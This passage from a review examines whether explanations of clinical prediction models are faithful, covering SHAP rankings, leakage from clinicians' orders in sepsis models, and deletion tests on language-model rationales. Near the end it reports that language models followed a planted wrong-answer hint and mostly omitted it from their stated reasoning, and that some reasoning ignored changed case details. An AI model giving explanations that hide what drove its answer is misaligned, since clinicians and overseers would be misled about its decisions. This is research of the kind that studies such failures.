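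The regions are imperfect standards. AV block delays the signal on its way to the ventricles, and cardiologists recognise it by a long PR interval. A network that measures this interval has to detect where the QRS complex starts, so some credit for the QRS complex would be reasonable even though it lies outside the region.

### Deterioration and readmission models

Hospital records offer no such regions, and the reference list is often looser. Before their benchmark based on recorded alarms, Brankovic and her team had compared explanations of similar models with expert knowledge. Brankovic, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR*, listed the five most important variables in each of three models that predict deterioration on an adult ward:

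| Rank | Boosted trees, SHAP | Logistic regression, coefficients | Neural network, Deep Taylor decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length of stay | Length of stay | Level of consciousness |
| 2 | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow rate |
| 3 | Systolic pressure | Number of systolic readings | Number of events measured |
| 4 | Number of vital signs recorded | Number of respiratory rate readings | Number of vital signs recorded |
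| 5 | Lowest oxygen saturation | Diastolic pressure | Oxygen saturation |

No two of these three lists share more than two variables. Every entry still fits the paper's description of what experienced clinicians recognise as important, because that description is broad. It covers consciousness, breathing, blood pressure, length of stay and how often staff took measurements, and the last two reflect care as much as illness. Brankovic and colleagues call the match reasonable but inconsistent across the methods.

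For children's readmission to hospital, the paper uses a more specific list of five predictors, which came from senior health care administrators, not doctors. The predictors are previous inpatient visits, previous emergency visits, age, socioeconomic status and a stay of more than a day. Only one of them was among the top five for logistic regression. The paper reports that SHAP identified at least three, but that count depends on generous matching. The only variables in the printed SHAP list that could plausibly match are previous inpatient stays, length of stay and a variable for admissions planned on the same day.

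Some of the disagreement may come from the models, as in the later benchmark, because each method explained a different model. Brankovic and colleagues note that when variables depend on each other, as vital signs do, different models can pick different variables from the same group.

### When the variable is right but its effect looks wrong

A variable can also appear on two lists of important variables but have a different effect in each case. Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, trained four models on American intensive-care records to predict death in hospital. Largely the same variables were important in all four models. The coma score ranked first in three of them, and temperature was among the top twelve in all four. SHAP plots showed how each model's prediction changed with a variable's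 value. The table gives accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

| Model | Accuracy | High temperature | Low white blood cell count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | lowers predicted risk | raises it |
| Adaptive boosting | 0.863 | lowers it | raises it |
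| Logistic regression | 0.855 | lowers it | lowers it |
| Naive Bayes | 0.816 | raises it | raises it slightly |

Medical theory holds that very high and very low values of both variables are dangerous, and the least accurate model fits this theory best. One patient had a temperature of 40.6 °C. This was the second most important reason for predicting survival in two of the models, but the most important reason for predicting death in naive Bayes. The patient survived, though one case can't show which model was right.

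If cold patients die more often, logistic regression has to treat fever as protective, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall with temperature. The random forest has no such restriction, so it may have found a real pattern in the records. Intensive-care patients with a fever may more often have an infection that doctors can treat. In that case the attribution is faithful and the prediction is useful, but a doctor who took it to mean that fever is good for patients would be badly misled.

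A display like GITO's, which drops the signs of its scores, would show "temperature" for all four models and look equally plausible each time. Comparing directions as well as names makes a match by chance much less likely.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained a model to follow the directions clinicians expect between certain variables and survival. They surveyed five clinicians about men treated for prostate cancer and, after a discussion with one of their clinical collaborators, chose nine variables, such as age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise the predicted chance of surviving ten years. A model trained on 68,345 patients without these constraints violated them for several variables, including tumour stage. A model trained with the constraints satisfied them, and both models had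 an area under the ROC curve of 0.77.

A hospital therefore couldn't choose between the two models on accuracy alone. But when trained on only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained model was more accurate. This is good evidence that the clinicians' expectations contained information about the outcome that the data alone provided only in larger samples.

Vallon and colleagues also showed six clinicians pairs of SHAP plots for 216 patients, with one plot from each model, and asked which prediction looked better. Clinicians saw the difference between the models more clearly when the models' ways of predicting differed more. Clinicians' reactions to an attribution can therefore give some information about a model, at least if the models differ a lot and the plots show whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction.

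### Agreement as reassurance

Recent prediction papers often cite agreement between the highlighted variables and those that clinicians use as support for their models. In *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, Zhou, Luo and Du (2026) used ECG measurements from 11,692 recordings to develop models that detect a thickened left ventricle. Their best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.986. T-wave and ST-segment measurements on the left side of the chest, which change in a pattern that cardiologists know well, had the highest SHAP values. Zhou, Luo and Du call this agreement "reassuring" and conclude that the attributions validate how the models reach their decisions.

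If the attribution is faithful, a mismatch between the highlighted variables and those clinicians use can expose a gross error, such as reliance on a monitor's serial number. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes*, a 2026 review of models for patients who receive a shunt in the liver, notes that SHAP can reveal data leakage, in which an input gives away the answer. A drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis would be such an input. Agreement also gives a model face validity, meaning that it appears to measure what it should. If two models are equally accurate on the available data, it seems sensible to prefer the one that fits what doctors already know, because established relationships are more likely to hold at another hospital.

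In Zhou and colleagues' study, however, some agreement was to be expected. Cardiologists had assigned the diagnoses by reading the same ECGs, without scans to confirm that the muscle was thick, and the inputs came from programs designed to measure what cardiologists look at. A model could hardly reproduce cardiologists' readings from these measurements without relying on some of what cardiologists use. The attributions may well be faithful, since SHAP values can be computed exactly for tree-based models like this one. But the match shows that the model learned how cardiologists label ECGs, and is only weak evidence that those measurements identify a thickened ventricle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the labels, but don't connect it to the reassurance drawn from the agreement.

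They also interpret opposite results as support. Older diagnostic criteria for the condition use the height of the QRS complex. This height ranked near the top with one set of measurements, which they take as direct validation of the criteria, and lower with the other two, which they take as consistent with the criteria's known weakness. The top variable in one analysis came from a part of the ECG that doctors often overlook, and they present this as a sign of its potential value.

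Other papers similarly treat expected variables as confirming the model and unexpected ones as discoveries, an approach under which no ranking can count against the model. Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, ranked 1,714 variables in a model of recovery after stroke. Top variables such as the stroke severity score matched clinicians' expectations. The ratio of two blood proteins did not, and the researchers treated this ratio as a previously unknown prognostic factor. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) reports that a comparison of SHAP and LIME with cardiologists' features showed strong agreement with clinical knowledge and also identified "additional informative signal characteristics".

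Agreement with clinicians has become part of some formal scores. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) proposes a measure called Feature Importance Clarity, which depends partly on whether a model's top variables are the ones clinical experts would expect. The paper treats a model of iron deficiency that ranks haemoglobin and ferritin highest as more trustworthy than one that gives high importance to a variable without a clear clinical rationale. The framework separately measures how accurately the explanations represent the model's behaviour. Without this second measure, a model that ignored haemoglobin would score higher if an unfaithful explanation named it.

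Some papers are more careful about what clinicians' agreement with a ranking shows. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one hospital rated the SHAP rankings highly for how well they fit clinical experience. The paper calls these ratings a hypothesis-generating indicator of acceptability and treats the rankings as specific to the model.

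### How much a match can prove

To judge how much support agreement gives, one has to ask how often an unfaithful explanation would also agree. Imagine 200 explanations, of which half are faithful. Suppose that 80 of the 100 faithful ones name the variables clinicians expect, and that 70 of the 100 unfaithful ones do so too. These figures are invented. Someone who sees an explanation that names the expected variables should then put the probability that it is faithful at

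$$\frac{80}{80+70}=53\%.$$

The match raises the probability that the explanation is faithful from 50 to 53 per cent. A mismatch would be more informative, because it would lower the probability to $20/(20+30)=40$ per cent. If only 10 of the unfaithful explanations named the expected variables, a match would raise the probability to 89 per cent.

Nobody has measured these rates for clinical models in general, but the rate for unfaithful explanations may often be high, for three reasons. Observational Shapley values can assign importance to an expected variable that the model ignores, as they did with body mass index. The chi-squared test and the height of an ECG trace both highlighted expected features, although neither method uses a model. Almost any explanation will match a list of expected variables if the list is long enough.

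Seeing the same match in many patients adds less evidence than it appears to, because whatever makes an unfaithful method highlight lactate for one patient will probably make it highlight lactate for the next. If each patient were an independent test, ten matches in a row would raise the probability that the method is faithful from 50 to 79 per cent, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

The simplest way to make agreement more informative would be to have clinicians write a short list of variables, with the expected directions, before they see any attributions, and then to report how often variables chosen at random would match the list equally well. Zhang and colleagues named seven decisive variables, two of which were among the five that GITO displayed for the patient with septic shock. If all seven were among the model's 25 inputs, five variables drawn at random would include at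 least two of them 44 per cent of the time.

The list should also address the same question as the model. Doctors asked about the risk of heart disease would name smoking as a reason to expect it, but many of the doctors in Plymouth treated smoking as a reason not to prescribe. A model that predicts a treatment's effect should be compared with a list of what clinicians consider effect modifiers, rather than warning signs.

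A more demanding approach is to measure how often unfaithful explanations agree with clinicians. Researchers could train a model on records containing a planted shortcut, such as a monitor serial number that predicts death, then remove the shortcut to confirm that the model depends on it and hardly at all on lactate. Any explanation that ranks lactate first would therefore be unfaithful. The share of explanations that do this estimates, for that explanation method and kind of data, the figure that was 70 per cent in the invented example.

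Alternatively, researchers can first test whether an attribution is faithful by removing variables, and then consult clinicians. If it passes, they no longer need the clinicians' agreement as evidence that it is faithful. They can instead use the comparison to see whether the model relies on the variables clinicians would expect. A mismatch can point to an error in the model, a gap in the clinicians' knowledge, or a poor list of variables.

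## Variables that record clinicians' own decisions

In two of the three deterioration models that Brankovic and colleagues explained, the number of vital signs recorded was among the five most important variables. Nurses check a patient more often when they are worried, so this count reflects their concern as well as the patient's condition. Laboratory tests are similar. A lactate result often exists because someone suspected sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and ordered the test. A model can learn from either the lactate level or the fact that someone ordered the test.

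Sicker patients also have much longer records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' fitness scale) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

### When the order predicts more than the result

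Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well test orders predict survival. They took 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005 and checked whether the records listed them as alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 common tests, they first considered only whether the patient had had the test, not the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was associated with survival for 233 tests, or 86 per cent. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests from routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive.

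The white blood cell count shows how timing can outweigh a result. Overall, 94.3 per cent of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 86.7 per cent of those with a low count and 87.9 per cent of those with a high one. But the time of the test could reverse the order:

| When the patient had the test | Result | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | high | 91.4% |
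| Less than a day after the previous count | normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous count | low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous count | high | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood count in the middle of the night, or repeat one within a day, unless they think the patient is ill.

For 210 tests, Agniel and colleagues then used pairs of consecutive tests to compare two sets of predictors. One contained the results and whether the laboratory had flagged them as abnormal. The other contained the hour and weekday of each test and the time between them. All the models also included age, sex and race.

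| Best model | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Results and timing together | 127 |
| Results alone | 26 |
| Timing alone | 21 |
| Neither improved on age, sex and race | 36 |

Results or timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing predicted better than results for 118 of these (68 per cent). The best single predictor was the time between tests for 76 tests and the result for 56.

These models were deliberately crude, and each used only one kind of test. The hour of a blood count might add less to the predictions of a model that also had the patient's diagnoses and dozens of other results. Some test results also vary naturally over the day, so part of the hour's predictive value may be biological. But as Agniel and colleagues point out, the hour of the test doesn't affect the patient's health.

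### Predicting outcomes from what doctors did

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, went further and used no test results. They trained neural networks on demographic data, details available at admission, and billing charges from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The charges list the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received on the first day. The table compares the networks' areas under the ROC curve with the best published figures for models that used the full record, including vital signs, test results and notes.

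| Outcome | Charges, without results | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call tests, prescriptions and referrals "clinician-initiated" data if they aren't routine for the patients in question. This category can include the order for a test but not the result. They argue that a model with accuracy similar to what they report may merely be drawing on clinicians' own decisions, and that a model should be more accurate than that before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients.

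The gap is larger than it looks, because for a pair of patients, one who died and one who survived, the charges model gives the survivor the higher risk of death 11 per cent of the time, and the full-record model 5 per cent. But the comparison is rough, since the full-record models came from only two hospitals and had a full 24 hours of data, while the charges model had half an hour for a patient admitted at 11.30 pm.

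The result shows that a model can reach respectable accuracy without any measurements of the patient's body. But even equal accuracy wouldn't show that the full-record models rely on doctors' orders. If orders and vital signs carry much of the same information, a model could get it from either, and only an ablation of the full-record model would show which.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how this could mislead a doctor. The doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules out the condition, but the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then start looking for a cause of the high risk, when the only cause is the doctor's own earlier suspicion.

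### Sepsis models before and after doctors act

A sepsis alarm is useful mainly if it goes off before doctors suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether a widely used model from Epic, a company that sells hospital record software, does so. The model rescores each patient every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis.

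Kamran and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised possible sepsis. In 85 per cent of stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria, and a lactate test was the most common first order. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders.

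| Predictions included | Epic's model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Only before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 0.51 |

An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, so Epic's model could not identify these patients before somebody had started to act. At the hospital's alarm threshold, it detected one in five cases of sepsis, and 95 per cent of its alarms were for patients who did not develop it.

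It is harder to say how much of the drop came from reliance on the orders. The model without orders also fell, by 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's, so much of the decline may be because patients look less ill earlier on. The scoring may also have contributed, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria 5 hours after admission, whereas those without it stayed for 86 hours and had far more chances to get a high score. The larger fall in Epic's model is still some evidence that it used clinicians' suspicion.

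*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported consistent results from elsewhere. It examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in 2023 and found a median warning time of 0 minutes. Epic disputed the Michigan findings. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, that organisations using the model in other workflows had reported better patient outcomes.

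The second version of Epic's sepsis model is a collection of decision trees that each health system trains on its own patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it on 198,494 hospital visits without showing doctors the scores. The area under the ROC curve was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the research definition they had trained it on. The area did not fall when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not significantly degrade before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

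Accuracy did not fall when the study counted only predictions made before cultures and antibiotics, but this is weak evidence of early warning. The study defines the onset of Sepsis-3 as the time of a culture or antibiotic, so the main analysis had already left out most later predictions, and excluding the rest could hardly change the result. Accuracy did fall slightly under a definition whose onset depends instead on signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

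The fall to 0.75 may overstate the model's reliance on lactate orders. The area under the precision-recall curve also rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that a larger share of the patients in this analysis had sepsis. If most of these patients were ill enough for a doctor to order lactate later, the model would have found it harder to distinguish those with sepsis from those without. The model also scored 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, another group with more sepsis.

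*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 for the model's second version in four American health systems, along with many false alarms. A high area doesn't by itself show whether the model's predictions added to what the doctors already knew.

The choice of outcome can create this problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. A model trained to predict that onset can therefore learn from what clinicians did in the hours before it.

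### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still rejected the network, because a simpler method trained on the same kind of data had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

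The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a meeting abstract from AAAS. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

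The rule therefore accurately predicted what happened under usual care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would be dangerous. That decision requires a counterfactual prediction of the patient's risk without intensive care. The records contained little evidence about that risk, because few patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma rule too. They could have corrected that error, but they could not see what other patterns like it the network had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive treatment, and the network might then have recommended sending them home.

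Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 of the project's patients to fit a model that adds up a separate curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables. Its accuracy was 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Because the model consists of these curves and terms, plots of them show exactly how it makes predictions. The plots showed that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. The original project's researchers had not noticed the last two effects, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same cause as the asthma effect.

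The asthma curve was useful because it looked wrong. A display that omits whether each variable raises or lowers the risk, as GITO's does, would have listed "asthma" as an important variable, and doctors would have found that sensible. An explanation adjusted to fit their expectations would have been worse, because it would have shown asthma raising the predicted risk when the model lowered it.

A doctor can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The records don't show how large the new term should be, so someone has to choose its size. The repair should also make the model slightly less accurate on the old records, in which asthma was associated with survival. Retraining without the asthma variable is less reliable, because the model could learn the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease. Caruana (2022) notes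 in a set of slides that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under usual care.

### What "lactate" on the screen can refer to

The pneumonia model also contained a curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test. Most patients had a recorded value of 0, which no living person has, because the dataset used 0 when the test was missing or assumed to be normal. The model assigned a lower risk to these patients, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. A display with the line "blood urea nitrogen: lowers risk" would therefore often refer to a test that nobody had done.

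The dataset recorded a heart rate of 0 for 91 per cent of patients and contained no heart rates between 40 and 120.

The same can happen with lactate. Suppose a model's predicted risk of death is

$$F=0.04+0.10\,m+0.06\,mn+0.05\,ml,$$

where $m$ is 1 if someone ordered a lactate test, $n$ is 1 if the order came at night, and $l$ is 1 if the result was high. The hospital's software adds up the attributions for all three inputs and shows the total under the name of the test. The baseline is a patient without a lactate test.

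| Order | Result | Predicted risk | Score shown for "lactate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.04 | 0 |
| By day | normal | 0.14 | +0.10 |
| By day | high | 0.19 | +0.15 |
| At night | normal | 0.20 | +0.16 |

The patient with a normal result at night has the highest score. A doctor who sees "lactate: +0.16" will probably assume the lactate was high and find the explanation convincing. The score is faithful, since the lactate inputs account for exactly 0.16 of the prediction, but the doctor has misunderstood what the model used, despite recognising the variable's name.

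Checking that the model's important variables match clinicians' own list can't reveal the mistake, because the clinicians who listed lactate presumably meant the result. A removal test may miss it too. Replacing this patient's lactate result with a normal value doesn't change the prediction, which suggests that the model ignores lactate, but deleting the whole test from the record lowers the prediction by 0.16. Researchers who report that they "removed lactate" need to specify which of these they did.

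The model also depends on the hospital's testing practices. If the hospital started to measure lactate in every patient on arrival, the order would no longer indicate suspicion, but the model would still add at least 0.10 to every patient's predicted risk.

### Remedies and their cost

An order placed an hour ago is available when the model makes its prediction, unlike the inputs behind ordinary data leakage. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends tracing where each input came from. It then recommends testing the model at the stage where hospitals will use it, and again using only data from before chosen signs that clinicians had recognised the problem. Because any such sign is only a proxy for recognition, the paper also recommends repeating the second test with other signs.

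Testing a model on predictions made before clinicians act does not change the model, but it can greatly lower the reported accuracy, which fell from 0.62 to 0.47 in Michigan. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants early warnings. A hospital planning how many beds it will need may reasonably prefer a model that makes full use of what doctors already suspect.

A model can take the result, the order and its timing as separate inputs without losing accuracy, and may gain some. Models that used both results and timing performed best for 127 of the 210 tests in Boston. The software must also show each input's attribution score separately, which reveals the model's reliance on orders but doesn't reduce it.

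Dividing the credit between an order and its result takes care, because a result can't exist without an order. For the patient with a high lactate by day, one of the two sequences that the Shapley value averages adds the high result before the order, which doesn't change the prediction. The order therefore gets 0.125 and the result only 0.025. Adding the order first and then the result, as they occur in practice, gives the order 0.10 and the result 0.05, which is easier to defend here.

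Removing orders from the inputs is the most drastic remedy. In Michigan, the model without orders was less accurate than Epic's by 0.02 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and more accurate by 0.04 before clinicians acted. This suggests that removing orders reduces accuracy little when an early warning matters, although the model's score of 0.51 before clinicians acted is still useless. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing orders, because Epic had developed its model on data from three other organisations. To measure that effect for a particular model, developers would have to train it with and without orders on the same patients.

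A hospital could put the orders in a separate model instead of discarding them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest comparing a model of doctors' actions with one that reads the patient's scans directly. If the doctors' actions imply a low risk but the scan implies a high one, either the second model has misread the scan or the doctors have missed something, and both possibilities are worth checking.

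Developers can't easily remove every trace of clinicians' suspicion from a model's inputs. The Michigan model without orders still used nursing scores, which depend partly on a nurse's judgement. Filling in missing results doesn't fully hide which tests clinicians chose to run. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimates missing values among 39 laboratory measurements before predicting, and acknowledges that the pattern of testing remains partly accessible to the model. GITO fills gaps with the last recorded value, so its encoder could in principle infer from a perfectly constant lactate that nobody had repeated the test.

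Written notes are even harder to clean. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) warns that they can reflect decisions before anyone formally carries them out, and that filtering by time or deleting obvious terms leaves indirect clues. If a doctor writes "worried about sepsis, will check lactate", a model can use the suspicion recorded in the note before there is any order to remove from the data.

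## Written rationales from language models

Some clinical software explains its output in sentences, which a language model usually writes. In *self-explanation*, a language model answers a clinical question and gives reasons for its answer. In *narration*, a separate model makes the prediction, an attribution method scores the variables, and the language model turns the scores into prose.

A self-explanation is unfaithful if the answer didn't depend on the reasons given. A narration can fail in two places, because the scores may misdescribe the prediction and the text may misdescribe the scores. Suppose a prediction depends mainly on lactate:

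| The scores rank first | The text names | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| lactate | lactate | nothing |
| lactate | heart rate | the narration |
| heart rate | heart rate | the scores |
| heart rate | lactate | both, although the text is right by luck |

A doctor who compares the text with the scores would approve the third row and reject the fourth.

In GITO's display, GPT-4o described the five attribution scores in words and gave its own preference among the four treatment options, with reasons.

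### Deleting the findings that a model cites

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) applied a removal test to language models' explanations of their own answers. They gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical licensing questions that each describe a patient and offer five answers. Each model chose an answer and named the clinical concepts behind it, usually five. They then deleted one concept from the case, asked the model again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed.

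Only 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts passed. The share was lowest for symptoms (19.2 per cent of 156 concepts) and highest for anatomical concepts, such as a heart defect (31.8 per cent of 170). Bolla and colleagues therefore advise particular caution with explanations that rely on symptoms. The gap is probably not due to chance, but an automatic rule sorted the concepts into types and may have misclassified some.

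The paper reports no control in which the researchers asked the question again without deleting anything. This matters because language models often vary their answers. In a separate experiment, Bolla and colleagues put each unchanged question to each model ten times:

| Model | Deletions that changed the answer | Unchanged repeats that departed from the model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 8% |
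| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 28% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 13% | 9% |

Deleting a cited concept from a question changed OpenBioLLM's answer about as often as repeating the question unchanged, assuming both experiments used the same degree of randomness. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, the deletions themselves clearly had some effect.

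Random variation could also explain the paper's most surprising result, that deletions changed 39.8 per cent of wrong answers but only 21.2 per cent of correct ones. A model's answers are more likely to be unstable on questions it gets wrong, and an unstable answer may change no matter what the researcher deletes. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and make up the reasons afterwards.

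The paper's worked example has the same weakness. GPT-4o mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among its reasons. Both count as causal in the example, although neither appears in the case as printed. The model inferred both, so they could not be deleted from the description of the patient.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. On average, this changed the answer for about 10 per cent of the steps.

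They also conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, but their own figures show that removals slightly lowered the overall accuracy of all three models. They based the conclusion on a comparison between the share of wrong answers that a removal corrected and the share of right answers that it spoiled. ChatGPT got only eight questions wrong, so a few lucky corrections produced a high rate.

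Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence of unfaithful explanations. They added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct, and the models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time. Without the hint, the models had answered 86 to 92 per cent of the questions correctly, so the hint must have caused most of these errors. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. When the hint changed the answer, an explanation that omits it is seriously incomplete.

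### Reasons that back each other up

Removing one concept at a time can undercount the reasons a model uses. Suppose a model diagnoses sepsis whenever a patient has at least two of three findings: fever, low blood pressure and high lactate. A patient has all three, and the model cites them all in its rationale. Deleting any one leaves two, so the diagnosis stays the same and the test counts none of the reasons as causal, even though deleting any two would change the diagnosis. Shapley values would give each finding a third of the credit.

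Exam questions probably contain many such cases, because question writers tend to include several findings that point to the same diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues therefore call their 10 per cent a lower bound, though it isn't strictly one, since some answers may have changed by chance. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also object that the test can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere.

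Bolla and colleagues' results are consistent with redundancy. Deleting a concept MiniMax had cited changed its answer for 3.5 per cent of such concepts on easy questions and 38.2 per cent on the 23 hardest. Easy questions may offer several clues to the same answer, while hard ones may depend on a single finding. The results would also fit a model that uses shortcuts on easy questions or guesses on hard ones. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to delete the cited concepts in groups as well as one at a time, and repeat the unchanged question as a control.

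Another test is to change a finding instead of deleting it, and check whether the written reasoning reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, took questions from four medical collections and changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed its severity. In 72.9 per cent of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. In one example, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a question with "acute mountain sickness" changed to "chronic", and its reasoning was still about the acute form.

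That example is a plain misreading, but many of the other cases may not be. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. A faithful explanation may not need to mention a change that doesn't affect the right answer. A doctor would probably not mention that a patient with a broken wrist is 45 rather than 50, either. The 72.9 per cent therefore includes details that the models overlooked and others that they may have correctly treated as irrelevant. It also comes from fairly small open models, because the full reasoning of the commercial ones was not available.

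Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed almost unchanged when they damaged a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from it, and that asking for an answer without any reasoning did not lower accuracy. This suggests that the models didn't need the text to reach their answers. The stated reasons may still have been true, just as a doctor who recognises shingles at a glance and writes the justification afterwards may correctly report that they based the diagnosis on the rash.

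### Using an explanation to predict a model's answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar cases. They tested 18 language models on seven datasets, three of them medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence). Each case was a short description of a person, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about it.

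The test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question about one patient and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another real patient from the dataset who differs in at most two variables.
3. Another language model, the predictor, guesses what the model under test will answer for the second patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The model under test answers for the second patient, which shows whether the guesses were right.

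If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the predictor's accuracy without and with the explanation, the measure is

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}.$$

Normalized simulatability gain is the share of the predictor's error that explanations remove. If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 means that the predictor makes no errors when given the explanations, and a negative gain means that the explanations mislead it.

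Averaged over five predictors, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across models. Among the datasets, it was highest on the diabetes data, at 43 per cent, and lowest on moral dilemmas about traffic accidents, at 6 per cent.

The sepsis example shows how this result can be compatible with low scores on deletion tests. Suppose the model's explanation is that it diagnoses sepsis when a patient has at least two of the three findings. None of the findings passes the deletion test, so the explanation scores 0 on that measure. It scores 1 on the other measure because an observer who knows the rule can predict the model's answer for every other patient. Mayne and colleagues similarly criticise tests that change a single concept, because such tests can miss how concepts interact.

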